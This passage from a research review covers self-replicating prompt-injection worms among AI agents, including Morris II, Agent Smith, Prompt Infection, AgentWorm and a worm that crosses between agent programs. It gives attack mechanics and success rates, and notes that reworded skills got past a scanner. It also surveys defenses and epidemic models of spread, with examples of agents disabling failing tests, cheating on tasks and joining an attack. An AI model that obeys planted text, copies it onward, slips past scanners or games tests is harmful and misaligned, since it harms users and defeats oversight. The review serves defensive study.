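4. The recipient's assistant stores the email, and the cycle starts again.

The planted text combines a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to set aside its rules) with instructions to copy the text and to do harm. The model's output must reproduce the whole text, along with anything the model has stolen, so that any assistant that later processes the output also receives the text.

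The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. An infected assistant compromised one new assistant for about every five emails it generated. They also measured how performance changed with the number of steps and the model. The original version of the worm targeted Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients*.

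Cohen and colleagues attacked only an application they had written, to avoid releasing a worm. They call the worm "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

Copying the worm into each output also makes it easier to catch. The researchers' guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, flags outputs that resemble the input too closely. It caught every worm in their tests, including ones with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, an office whose assistants write 1,000 harmless emails a day would get about 15 false alarms daily.

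### Agent Smith: one image (2024)

In *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), software rather than the model did the copying. The simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that takes images as well as text. In each round, the agents chatted in random pairs, with one asking and the other answering. The asking agent's retrieval system picked an image from its album of up to ten, which the agent sent with a question about it. The chat system then saved an exact copy of the image in the partner's album.

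The researchers altered the pixels of an ordinary picture, too slightly for a person to notice, until the retrieval system chose it over other images and both the asking and answering models produced a preset harmful sentence. The models did not have to reproduce the image themselves.

The adversarial input started with one agent out of 256. By round 16, between 88% and 94% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once, and by round 24 more than 99% had. Jailbreaking one agent per round, without any copying, would have reached only 32 agents after 32 rounds. Text prompts that urged agents to spread a harmful message infected no agents, and neither did images with instructions written on them.

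The paper is best known for a simulation of a million agents, nearly all of which were infected before round 32. Its abstract describes the attack as starting from a single agent, but to save computation, the researchers started this run with the image in the albums of 1,024 agents, about 0.1% of the population.

When Gu and colleagues confined their changes to a border four pixels wide, the image still passed from album to album in some runs, but the agents carrying it often stopped producing the harmful sentence. Album size also affected the results, because a full album drops its oldest image. With room for only two images, 44% to 56% of agents produced the sentence in round 16, compared with 78% to 90% with room for ten. Gu and colleagues also derived a condition on the rates of infection and recovery under which the image dies out.

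The attack worked on a second model, InstructBLIP, and on a population split evenly between the two. But the researchers designed the image for that mixed population using both models, so the result doesn't show that an image made for one model would infect another.

### Prompt Infection: text passed down a chain (2024)

Lee and Tiwari hid their text in emails, PDFs and web pages. The agent that read the document passed its output to others with roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. Each infected agent had to ignore its own task and output the planted text in full. The last agent left the text out so that the user saw only the harmful result, such as a malicious link. Data theft required compromising at least three agents with different tools, and the text for this attack included a notes field where agents recorded what they found.

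To isolate the effect of copying, the researchers compared the self-copying text with one that only told the first agent to state an instruction for the next agent. When all agents shared a full message history, copying made scams, malware links and manipulated content 13.9% more successful with GPT-4o and 209% more successful with GPT-3.5. Data theft in longer chains was an exception. There, the text without copying did 8.5% better on average, probably because the self-copying text required agents that already had a complicated job to reproduce it as well. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying text was about 20% less successful than with the full history, but the other text rarely got past the second agent.

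GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o, partly because it was less capable. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or ran into an error.

The researchers also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. Each agent's memory system retrieved three memories at a time, partly based on a model's rating of their importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated the planted text 1.94 on average, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the researchers added a line aimed at the rating model, the score rose to 10. The infection then reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10, and by about turn 11 in a town of 50. The agents obeyed and copied the text in both versions, so the difference in spread came from their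 exposure to it.

### AgentWorm: a working agent program (March 2026)

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved from purpose-built applications to software that people use. They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer, and the copies exchanged messages through a relay that stood in for chat services. OpenClaw agents load an instruction file into the system prompt at the start of every session and can edit that file.

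An infected agent tried to persuade a newcomer to add the planted text to its instruction file. Once there, the text instructed the newcomer to carry out a harmful command at every restart and to pass the text on whenever it replied in a shared chat. The text could spread through a link to a web page, an add-on ("skill") that the infected agent recommended from a public marketplace, or a message containing the text itself. Only the message required a model to retype the text.

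A trial counted as a success only if the newcomer saved the text, ran the command after a restart and then passed the text on during a routine exchange. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful commands.

| Model | Web link | Skill | Text in a message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
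| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron often refused a link or a message but accepted a skill about nine times in ten. Installing a skill is routine, and the instruction to change the file was part of the skill's setup. Repeated attempts also made attacks on Kimi more successful, with 22% succeeding on the first attempt and 40% within three.

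In Zhang and colleagues' results, success sometimes depended on the harmful command, although they conclude that it doesn't. When the text arrived in a message, GLM-5 completed the full cycle in 62% of trials if the command collected information about the computer, but in only 16% if it fetched further instructions from an outside address.

The researchers tested how far the text could spread by running 90 chains of up to five steps. The average chain reached 4.8 steps with skills, 4.1 with links and 3.0 with text in a message. They don't say which model they used. If it was their default, MiniMax, which was the most compliant of the five models, other models might have broken the chains sooner. In 90 further trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the text from its file.

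The simulated chats contained no humans and little other traffic. Zhang and colleagues expect the spread to be slower in practice, because people might notice an odd request and other messages would compete for the agents' attention. On Hermes, another agent program, an adapted skill succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills before installing them. Its scanner blocked all the original versions, but the researchers got reworded ones past it.

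### A worm that crossed between agent programs (May 2026)

Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent programs, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. After a test account posted a single message in a Slack or Telegram channel, an agent saved the instructions in it, or a version of them, to a file of pending tasks that the software rereads on a schedule. At the next scheduled turn, the software loaded the file and the model posted a message that passed the instructions to other agents.

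The text travelled three steps within each program and three steps in a chain that crossed between programs, without anyone having to act after the first message. An infected agent with few permissions also got a more privileged one to execute commands for the attacker. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time, but the researchers don't report the number of trials.

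Agents summarize and rephrase what they pass on, so the researchers used an automated search to find text whose instructions would survive this. One model proposed candidates, another summarized and paraphrased them as an agent might, and a third judged whether the instructions still worked. Text refined this way kept its instructions better than unrefined text, though Zha and Wang report the trend without giving figures.

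### Where the carrier sits, and why reading matters

Across the three programs, Zha and Wang found 31 files that an agent could change and that the software would later load into the agent's context. The software put 26 in the user prompt and five in the system prompt. Models followed planted text more often in the user prompt than in the system prompt. Zha and Wang suggest this is because models treat user text as direct commands and because text just before a reply has more influence. They report compliance only as "high" for user prompts and "lower" for system prompts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

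Planted text can still be effective in a system prompt. AgentWorm's instruction file loads there, and agents in *Mind Viruses* passed on planted ideas most often from the character file, which also loaded there. Whether text loads automatically may matter more than exactly where it appears in the context.

Zha and Wang also argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing. In ordinary computer security, unauthorized writing corrupts a system and unauthorized reading leaks its secrets. Reading can also corrupt an agent, because what it reads affects its next decision. A planted file causes harm only if an agent later reads it while still able to send messages, run commands or save files, and then takes a risky action.

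They tested this by removing permissions in one of the programs:

| Permission removed | Planted text survives | Planted text spreads |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Sending messages | Yes | No |
| Writing files | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

An agent without read or write permission is of little use. Permissions also can't distinguish a legitimate note from a planted one, since saving and loading the file are both allowed. The researchers never removed read access, so the experiment doesn't compare the dangers of reading and writing. It does show that blocking writes alone isn't enough, because an agent can pass on what it has just read without saving it. A better test of their argument was a defense that stopped the software from loading suspect files into the context of an agent with risky permissions. Combined with limits on what agents could do after reading outside text, this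 defense blocked every attack they had demonstrated in that program.

### Exact copies and retold ideas

The distance a carrier travels depends partly on what makes the copy.

| Carrier | What makes the copy | Spread observed | Change along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (Agent Smith) | Chat software | Nearly all of 256 agents | None |
| Skill or link (AgentWorm) | Marketplace or web server | 4.8 or 4.1 steps on average, of 5 possible | None |
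| Text in a message (AgentWorm) | The model | 3.0 steps on average, of 5 possible | Commands grew vaguer and less authoritative |
| Text built to survive summaries (cross-platform worm) | The model | 3 steps | Wording could change |
| Idea saved in an agent's own files (*Mind Viruses*) | The model | Up to 10 meetings | Often milder, sometimes a different meaning |

Small copying errors add up when a model retypes a text. Suppose the text is 300 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability 0.999. The whole text comes out unchanged with probability 0.999^300, or about 74%. After five successive copies, that falls to 0.999^1,500, or about 22%. Most single-token errors don't stop the text from spreading, but an error in an address or in the instruction to copy can.

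Retelling doesn't need exact wording, so this kind of error hardly matters, but the attacker's message can lose content. In AgentWorm, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer, which the next agent could more easily decline. Some of the ideas in *Mind Viruses* spread well but no longer served their original purpose. Retellings that drop the request to pass the idea on will tend to disappear, whatever happens to the rest of the message.

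Exact copies are easier to stop than paraphrases because a scanner can search for the same string or file at every step. Deleting a malicious skill from the marketplace would also cut off every chain that depends on it, whereas a paraphrased idea has no central copy to delete. The Virtual Donkey catches text that a model repeats closely, but the published tests don't show whether it would catch an instruction that each agent puts in its own words.

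### Newer models and defenses

The three 2024 demonstrations used models that have since been replaced. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the Morris II attack still worked on more recent systems. The 2026 studies used newer models, but neither reports results for the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Evidence on those companies' more recent models comes from related tests, such as the public hijacking competition and *Mind Viruses*. In these tests, some models resisted planted instructions far better than others, and more capable models weren't always more resistant.

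Better models are more likely to recognize an attack, but they are also better at copying long text accurately and following complicated instructions. GPT-3.5's failures show how much these abilities can matter. A newer model may be harder to infect but spread the attack more effectively once infected.

Zhang and colleagues tested defenses with four of their models, on which attacks succeeded an average of 65% of the time without any defense. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55%, a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing instruction files at the request of messages, web pages or skills lowered it to 37%. The protective rule and the planted text could end up in the same file, and models often followed the planted text because its steps were more specific. The short warning in *Mind Viruses* worked much better, but the researchers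 tested it thoroughly on only one model, and the planted prompts openly asked agents to pass them on.

Blocking the agents' ability to run commands cut the overall success rate to zero because no harmful command ran, but the text still spread. Agents saved it in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the block, so monitoring only for harmful acts would have missed the spread. Similarly, some agents kept Agent Smith's image without producing its harmful sentence.

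Running the agents' tools in a disposable container worked better. Changes to the instruction file disappeared at the end of the session, so the text neither survived nor spread in any trial. The container would presumably also discard useful changes an agent made to the file. OpenClaw already includes this setting, but none of the 14 active set-ups that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had it switched on. With such a small sample, the true share of set-ups using it could be nearly a fifth, and people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

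### Attempts outside the laboratory

The researchers ran all five demonstrations on systems they controlled. *Compositional Threat Analysis* (August 2026) describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one that has been seen on public email systems. AgentHopper, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists among AI worms, is also a demonstration. It spreads between coding assistants through code repositories.

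*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) describes how a planted email got Google's Gemini assistant to leak information about a user's other emails. The researchers suggest that an attacker could extend this into a worm by harvesting contacts and emailing them the same text, but they didn't demonstrate that step.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that breaks into computers and uses a language model to work out how to attack each one. The worm doesn't depend on the victims having AI agents that read anything.

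The best record of public attempts is still the one from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where the most prominent campaign apparently did not spread beyond the few agents that first responded to it. Outsiders could check this because Moltbook's posts are public. If a similar attempt took place among private email assistants or in company chats, only the companies and their users could see the records.

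## Epidemic models of spread among agents

Researchers use epidemic models to predict whether an outbreak will grow or die out. The models combine how often one agent infects the next, how many other agents read what an infected agent writes, and for how long. Tests of self-copying inputs measure only the first of these. The models apply to an attacker's worm and to a bad note that an agent left by accident, so "infected" covers both here.

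### The states of a session

Wu and colleagues adapt a standard model of disease, with sessions in place of people. At any moment, each session is in one of four states:

- A susceptible session has a clean context.
- An exposed session has read a carrier but has not acted on it.
- An infected session acts on the behavior and can pass it on.
- A recovered session has stopped, either because it corrected itself or because someone reset or isolated it.

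In the web shop, agent B passed through the exposed state, while agent A went straight from susceptible to infected because no other agent's text prompted it. A session can also read a carrier without becoming infected.

SIR epidemic models assume that recovery brings immunity, as with measles, so an outbreak runs out of possible victims and ends. SIS models assume that recovered individuals can be infected again, as an agent can after its session is reset, so the infection can settle at a steady level.

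### The chance of at least one seed

If each of M independent tasks produces a seed with probability p, the chance of at least one seed is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 9.5% for 1,000 tasks, 63% for 10,000, and over 99.9% for 100,000.

Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts, workloads and model versions can make failures cluster, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a company runs 10,000 tasks a day and writes a new prompt every morning. One prompt in 100 raises the chance of a seed to 1 in 100 per task, and the others never produce any. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but now 99 days in 100 have no seeds and the other has about 100. Tests run on a day without seeds would not detect the problem.

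### The reproduction number

In the simplest case, the reproduction number R is the product of two quantities, taken while most sessions are still susceptible:

R = fan-out × adoption probability

Fan-out is the average number of other sessions that read what an infected session writes. It depends on how long the session stays infected and how often others read its writing. If three sessions a day read an infected session's notes, and someone resets it after half a day on average, the fan-out is 1.5. If each reader adopts the behavior with probability 0.8, R is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

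An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible, but a single seed can still fail by bad luck. Suppose the number of sessions that each infected session infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a steady average rate. With an average of 1.2, a seed infects nobody with probability e^(−1.2), or 30%. Let z be the chance that one infected session starts a chain that keeps growing. The chain dies out only if none of the sessions it infects starts a growing chain of its own, which has probability e^(−1.2z). So z must satisfy

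z = 1 − e^(−1.2z)

and the solution is about 0.31. One seed in this example has a 31% chance of causing a large outbreak. With 10,000 tasks and a seed rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of seeds is one, and the chance that at least one of them takes off is 1 − e^(−0.31), or about 27%.

When R is below 1, every chain eventually dies out. The expected number of sessions in a chain, including the seed, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), so an R of 0.9 gives ten sessions on average.

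Halving the seed rate in the example would reduce the chance of a large outbreak from 27% to about 15%. Lowering adoption from 0.8 to 0.6 would bring R down to 0.9 and rule out a large outbreak. Wu and colleagues make the general point that making seeds rarer does not change what happens after one appears.

### Two model families

Agents often run on different models, and a text that sways one model may not sway another. Suppose half the sessions run on family A and half on family B, and contacts are random. Adoption is still 0.8 when writer and reader belong to the same family, but only 0.2 when they don't. The fan-out of 1.5 splits evenly, so each infected session reaches 0.75 sessions in each family. The next-generation matrix records how many new infections result:

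| Infected session | New infections in A | New infections in B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| Family B | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 |

The reproduction number R is now the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually multiply each generation. Here both rows sum to 0.75, so R is 0.75. Mixing the families has lowered R from 1.2 to below 1, and the expected total from one seed is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 sessions, including the seed. If the seed is in family A, about 2.9 of the four sessions are in A and 1.1 are in B.

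The benefit depends on the mixture and on how much the families differ. With 90% of sessions in A and 10% in B, the same adoption rates give an R of about 1.09, and large outbreaks are possible again. With an even split, R reaches 1 once adoption across families rises to about 0.53. The cross-family rate of 0.2 used here is invented, and the real figure may be higher because models from different companies share some weaknesses.

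A matrix can also reveal a risk that separate tests of each group would miss. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses one, with made-up values, for networked agents that can write to shared places and more isolated agents that only consume some of what the networked agents produce. If each infected agent infects an average of 0.6 others in its own group, spread within either group alone dies out. But if it also infects an average of 0.5 agents in the other group, R is 1.1 and the infection can keep spreading.

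### Agent Smith's equation

Gu and colleagues derived an equation for their simulated chats, in which an adversarial image passed from one agent's album to another's. Let c be the share of agents holding the image. In each round, an asking agent that holds it passes it to a partner that doesn't with probability β, and any holder loses it with probability γ. For a large population, the share changes at the rate

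dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

In a random pair, the probability that the asker holds the image and the partner doesn't is c(1 − c). The first term is divided by 2 because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term accounts for holders that lose the image.

At the start, the share c is close to zero and 1 − c is close to 1, so c grows only if β/2 exceeds γ. The threshold is therefore β = 2γ, and β/(2γ) acts as the reproduction number. Above the threshold, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β from any starting value above zero, and at or below it the image dies out. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the ratio is 4 and the share settles at 75%. Raising γ to 0.4 would bring the ratio down to 1 and end the outbreak.

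Early growth is exponential, so the time to reach nearly everyone rises only with the logarithm of the population. If β is 1 and no agent ever loses the image, going from a million agents to a billion adds about 14 rounds. Under the same assumptions, the idealized equation gives about 15.5 rounds to reach 90% of 256 agents. This is close to the simulations, where it took 16 to 19 rounds before 90% of agents were producing the harmful sentence in the same round.

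Another parameter, α, is the chance that an agent holding the image produces the harmful sentence. The share of agents that visibly produce it is αc, but the threshold does not depend on α. A defense that only suppresses the harmful sentence would therefore hide the outbreak without slowing it.

### Reproduction numbers from simulated offices

The examples so far use invented rates or an artificial chat. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) attempts to measure R in a setting closer to office work. Thirty simulated users each had an assistant running on OpenClaw with private memory. The assistants could not message one another, but they read and wrote files that their users exchanged. Three files contained planted text telling an assistant to remember a goal and include it in whatever it wrote later. When infected assistants sent files to an outside service run by the attacker, the service restored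 the planted text in them to full length.

The researchers ran three such groups with each of four language models. They used the logs to work out who had infected whom, generally attributing an assistant's infection to the last file from an infected source that it had read beforehand. The table also gives the adoption rate per reading, which comes from smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants.

| Model | Adoption after reading an infected file | R for assistants infected by step 15 | R for steps 16–30 |
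|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

R started above 1 for every model and fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. By the end, the attack had reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on Luna and at least 90% of those running on GPT-OSS or DeepSeek. The number of infected assistants grew by roughly one every two steps, rather than exponentially, because assistants had to wait to encounter an infected file. Only 18% to 55% of readings by uninfected assistants, depending on the model, involved an infected file.

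DeepSeek adopted every time, but Kimi had the highest early R. These R estimates are based on 19 to 30 early infections per model, and one Kimi assistant infected 19 others. Without that assistant, Kimi's early R would be about 1.4.

### When one exposure is not enough

In the models above, every exposure has the same chance of causing infection. If that chance is 30%, one exposure infects 30% of readers, two infect 51% and three infect 66%, with each adding less than the one before. Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, a person needs reinforcement from several others, so the first exposures do little, the next few have a large effect, and the curve of adoption against exposure is S-shaped.

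In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how the probability that an agent adopts a claim varies with the number of its peers who have accepted it. They tested two small language models. They told a model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked it to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. They read the probability of adoption from the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampling an answer.

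The curves were S-shaped, and the researchers summarized each one by its threshold, the number of endorsing peers at which adoption reached 50%. For Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. The threshold also depended on the source. For Qwen2.5-3B, the threshold for a plausible claim was three expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones.

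An S-curve changes what the reproduction number can predict. Suppose, in an invented example, that each new session reads ten notes picked at random from the previous round and disables a failing test only if at least three of them recommend it. One bad note among thousands will almost never meet two others in the same reading, so R from a single seed is practically zero. The outcome depends on how many bad notes there are at the start:

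| Starting share of bad notes | Next round | After two rounds | After three rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% | about 0 |
| 15% | 18% | 26% | 51% | 95% |

The tipping point is about 13%. The system would appear safe in a test with one seed, but a bad prompt that caused many seeds on one day could push it past the tipping point.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then ran groups of 30 agents on simulated networks, where each agent saw how many of its neighbors believed the claim. Near the tipping point, runs with identical set-ups ended with either most agents believing the claim or only a few. Claims also spread further when an agent's neighbors were connected to one another, because agents in such neighborhoods are exposed repeatedly. With Qwen, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim on clustered networks, compared with 43% on nearly random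 networks with the same number of connections. Simple contagion is usually expected to spread further on the nearly random networks, because links to distant parts of a network reach more new agents.

Belief was also hard to reverse. The researchers gradually increased the share of agents that always believed the claim until the whole group believed it, then reduced that share to zero. The others went on believing, because each could see that its neighbors still did. If this holds for deployed agents, removing the original source of a false claim may not help once the group believes it.

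The main weakness is the prompt, because the standard persona described the agent as tending to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, which is close to asking for a threshold. Personas described as credulous adopted claims after one endorsement, and highly skeptical ones never did. The experiment also concerned stated beliefs about the weather and commuting times, and agents learned about all their peers in a single summary. The experiment shows that language models can behave this way, but not that they usually do.

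Other results look more like simple contagion. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 90% of the assistants infected by another assistant's file were infected by the first infected file they read. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated an evacuation in which agents saw and heard their neighbors and could become alarmed. An SIS model that allowed for a critical mass fitted no better than the ordinary one. Reinforcement may be necessary for a doubtful claim from a peer to spread, but not for a carrier built to convince on first reading. The finance-team experiment lies in between, since the agent often broke the rule even when no teammate had changed its mind, and almost always did when eight had.

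### Assumptions that agents break

The 31% chance of an outbreak assumed that infections are spread fairly evenly. When spread is uneven, more chains fail early, but those that survive grow much larger. If an infected session has a constant chance of recovery, some sessions stay infected much longer than others, and the same R of 1.2 gives only a 17% chance of an outbreak. In the simulated offices, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. With the pooled early R of 1.66 and the estimated unevenness, one infected assistant would start a large outbreak about 36% of the time, compared with 67% if infections followed a Poisson distribution.

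Independence also fails in the other direction when agents are copies of one model, because a text that convinces one copy may convince them all. With an average adoption of 0.2 and a fan-out of 1.5, R is 0.3, which seems to rule out large outbreaks. But if the average is 0.2 because one text in five convinces every copy and the others convince none, a convincing text that is copied unchanged has an R of 1.5 and a 58% chance of causing a large outbreak. About 12% of all seeds would then cause one.

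Infection and recovery rates also change over time. In Durupinar's simulated evacuation, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to a peak of 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at about 22% once agents reached safety. The SIS model fitted better than SIR, as expected for agents that can become alarmed again, but neither could match both the peak and the later level with a single infection rate and a single recovery rate. Agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face much faster after one of them posted a working result. In Agent Smith, an album drops its oldest image only when new ones fill it, so an agent is sure to keep the adversarial image for a while after receiving it. As more agents hold the image, a partner is also more likely to send a fresh copy before the album drops the old one.

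Most simple models also ignore an agent's earlier exposures. One Luna assistant in *Share-Borne AI Virus* read six infected versions of files and never adopted the goal. If each reading independently had a 69% chance of infecting the assistant, an assistant would resist all six about once in 1,100 cases, and the runs included only 90 Luna assistants. Something about that assistant's context or memory probably made it resistant. Repeated readings by one agent are therefore weaker evidence of how a text spreads than the same number of readings by different agents.

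Shared boards are the biggest difficulty for these models, which describe passage from one session to the next, because a post on a board can reach every agent at once. If 1,000 agents read a post and 1% adopt it, the original post has infected ten agents in one step. Those ten won't necessarily infect ten more each, because the remaining agents have already read the post and rejected it. The outbreak may end after one generation.

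Posts and files also outlast the sessions that wrote them. For a shared file, R is better calculated from the life of the carrier:

R = notes written per infected session × readers per day × days until removal × adoption probability

If each infected session writes one note, three sessions a day read it and 10% of them adopt the behavior, then the reproduction number R is 0.3 times the number of days the note survives. R is 0.6 if notes are deleted after two days and 3 if they are left for ten. Resetting the infected sessions changes neither figure. In one simulated office, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. In another, a chain of infection stalled for 23 steps, then resumed because its files were still in circulation.

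### What researchers have measured

| Quantity | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seed rate | Zero or one harmful run in 20 normal tasks for each model in RogueHandoff-20 | Enough ordinary work to detect rare events |
| Adoption | Many rates, after researchers supplied the harmful text | Rates for text that agents produce on their own |
| Fan-out | Counts in simulated offices, where the designers had fixed who reads what | Counts from agents in real use |
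| Recovery | No measurable loss of the planted goal from memory over up to 15 steps | How quickly people or monitoring software step in |

Researchers use assumptions where measurements are missing. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the measured success rates of their AgentWorm attack by an assumed five contacts per cycle, which gave an R of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They also assumed that 5% of infected agents recover per cycle, and projected that even in a population of 40,000 Kimi agents, about 95% would end up infected. With one contact per cycle, Kimi's R would be 0.4. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) likewise sets the chance of transmission per step at 0.45 and of recovery at 0.1 to decide which simulated agents encounter an extremist narrative. Such a simulation can show how agents respond to exposure, but not how fast a narrative would spread, because the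 transmission and recovery rates are inputs.

A harm rate from a single handoff isn't enough to estimate R, the average number of later sessions that each harmful session causes to do harm. R also depends on how many later sessions read each session's work, which RogueHandoff-20 had no way to measure. In that benchmark, DeepSeek did harm in 85% of the scenarios it took over. If one later session reads its work on average, R would be at most about 0.85, and the chain would die out. With five readers, R could be as high as 4.25.

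A session can also do something harmful without writing anything down, or pass on an instruction that it never carries out itself, as the AgentWorm agents did when Zhang and colleagues stopped them from running commands. The harm rate can therefore be higher or lower than the adoption rate that the formula needs. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues do not estimate R. They propose instead to run whole groups of agents and record which session read which text, what it then did and wrote, and when it stopped.

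## Telling contagion from a common cause

The records that Wu and colleagues propose would also test the assumption in epidemic models that affected agents picked up the behavior from one another. Copies of one model share their weights, and often a prompt, a task and a test environment as well. If 60 of them disable a failing test, we can't tell from the count alone whether they learned to do so from each other's notes or each did what the model tends to do in that situation.

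### An urn and a hidden tendency

Pólya's urn is a simple model of contagion. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. Each draw can represent an agent that picks a random note from a shared file, does what the note describes, and adds another note of the same kind. Red balls represent notes that describe a shortcut, and black balls represent notes that describe honest work.

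The chance of drawing seven reds and then three blacks is

(1/2 × 2/3 × … × 7/8) × (1/9 × 2/10 × 3/11) = 7! × 3!/11! = 1/1,320

Each of the 120 possible orders of seven reds and three blacks has a 1/1,320 chance, so the chance of seven reds in ten draws is 120/1,320, or 1/11. The same calculation gives 1/11 for every number of reds from zero to ten.

Now suppose the company writes a new prompt each morning, and the prompt gives every agent that day the same probability p of taking the shortcut. The agents share no file and never influence one another. Nobody knows p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of seven shortcuts followed by three honest runs is the average of p⁷(1 − p)³ over all values of p, which is again 1/1,320. The chance of seven shortcuts among ten agents, in any order, is again 1/11.

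The two processes give the same probability to every possible sequence of outcomes, as well as to every count. An investigator could watch ten agents a day for 1,000 days, write down every outcome in order, and still have no evidence for one process over the other. A strong cluster is evidence against the agents acting independently, like coin flips. If ten agents each flipped a fair coin, at least nine would do the same thing only 2% of the time, compared with 36% in either of these processes. A strong cluster therefore suggests that the agents have something in common, but it could be a file or a prompt.

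An investigator can tell the two cases apart by intervening. After the investigator sees one agent take the shortcut, the chance that the next one does so rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in both cases. With the shared file, it rises because there is now another red note to pick, and with the shared prompt, because the first agent's behavior suggests that p is high. But if the investigator makes the first agent take the shortcut, its behavior is not evidence about p, so the next agent's chance is still 2/3 with the shared file but only 1/2 with the shared prompt.

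### Two problems from social science

Social scientists have the same difficulty with people, which the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, because they respond to the kind of people in the group, or because they are similar and face similar conditions. Manski compared an observer of group behavior to someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together and does not know which causes the movement.

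A small example shows the problem in numbers. Suppose a company has many teams of agents. Let d be the share of a team's tasks that are hard and m the share of its agents that disable tests. If teammates influence one another, m depends partly on itself:

m = a + b·m + c·d

Here b is the strength of the influence, c is the direct effect of hard tasks, and a is a baseline. Solving for m gives

m = (a + c·d)/(1 − b)

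If the records of every team fit m = 0.1 + 0.4d, there may be no influence at all, with a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 0.4. But a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2 fit exactly as well. The company can't choose between these explanations by collecting the same records from more teams. If agents could no longer see what their teammates do, the rate would stay the same under the first explanation and halve under the second.

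*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, by Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas (2011), explains that people tend to form ties with others like themselves, so a person's behavior can predict a friend's later behavior even if neither influences the other. The same problem can arise with agents. In a hypothetical group, half the agents have impossible tasks, which makes them more likely both to look for a message board and to cheat. Agents who read the board would then cheat more often than those who don't, even if reading it has no effect.

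| Task | Uses the board | Agents | Agents that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Yes | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Impossible | No | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Solvable | Yes | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Solvable | No | 450 | 45 (10%) |

Overall, 54% of board users cheat, compared with 19% of the others. The difference disappears when comparing only agents with the same kind of task, but this works because the task is the only thing here that affects both whether an agent uses the board and whether it cheats. On the board that OpenAI's agents used in July, a large reasoning budget also made an agent more likely to take part, and some agents may have been more persistent for unrecorded reasons. So although over 90% of long-standing board users joined the attack on Hugging Face, that rate reflects both the board's influence and the kind of agent that used it.

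Shalizi and Thomas also showed that, conversely, contagion can be mistaken for a common cause. When similar people mostly copy one another, a trait that has no effect on their choices can appear to cause them. Likewise, if copies of one model read mainly each other's notes, a shortcut that spread through the notes could look like a property of the model.

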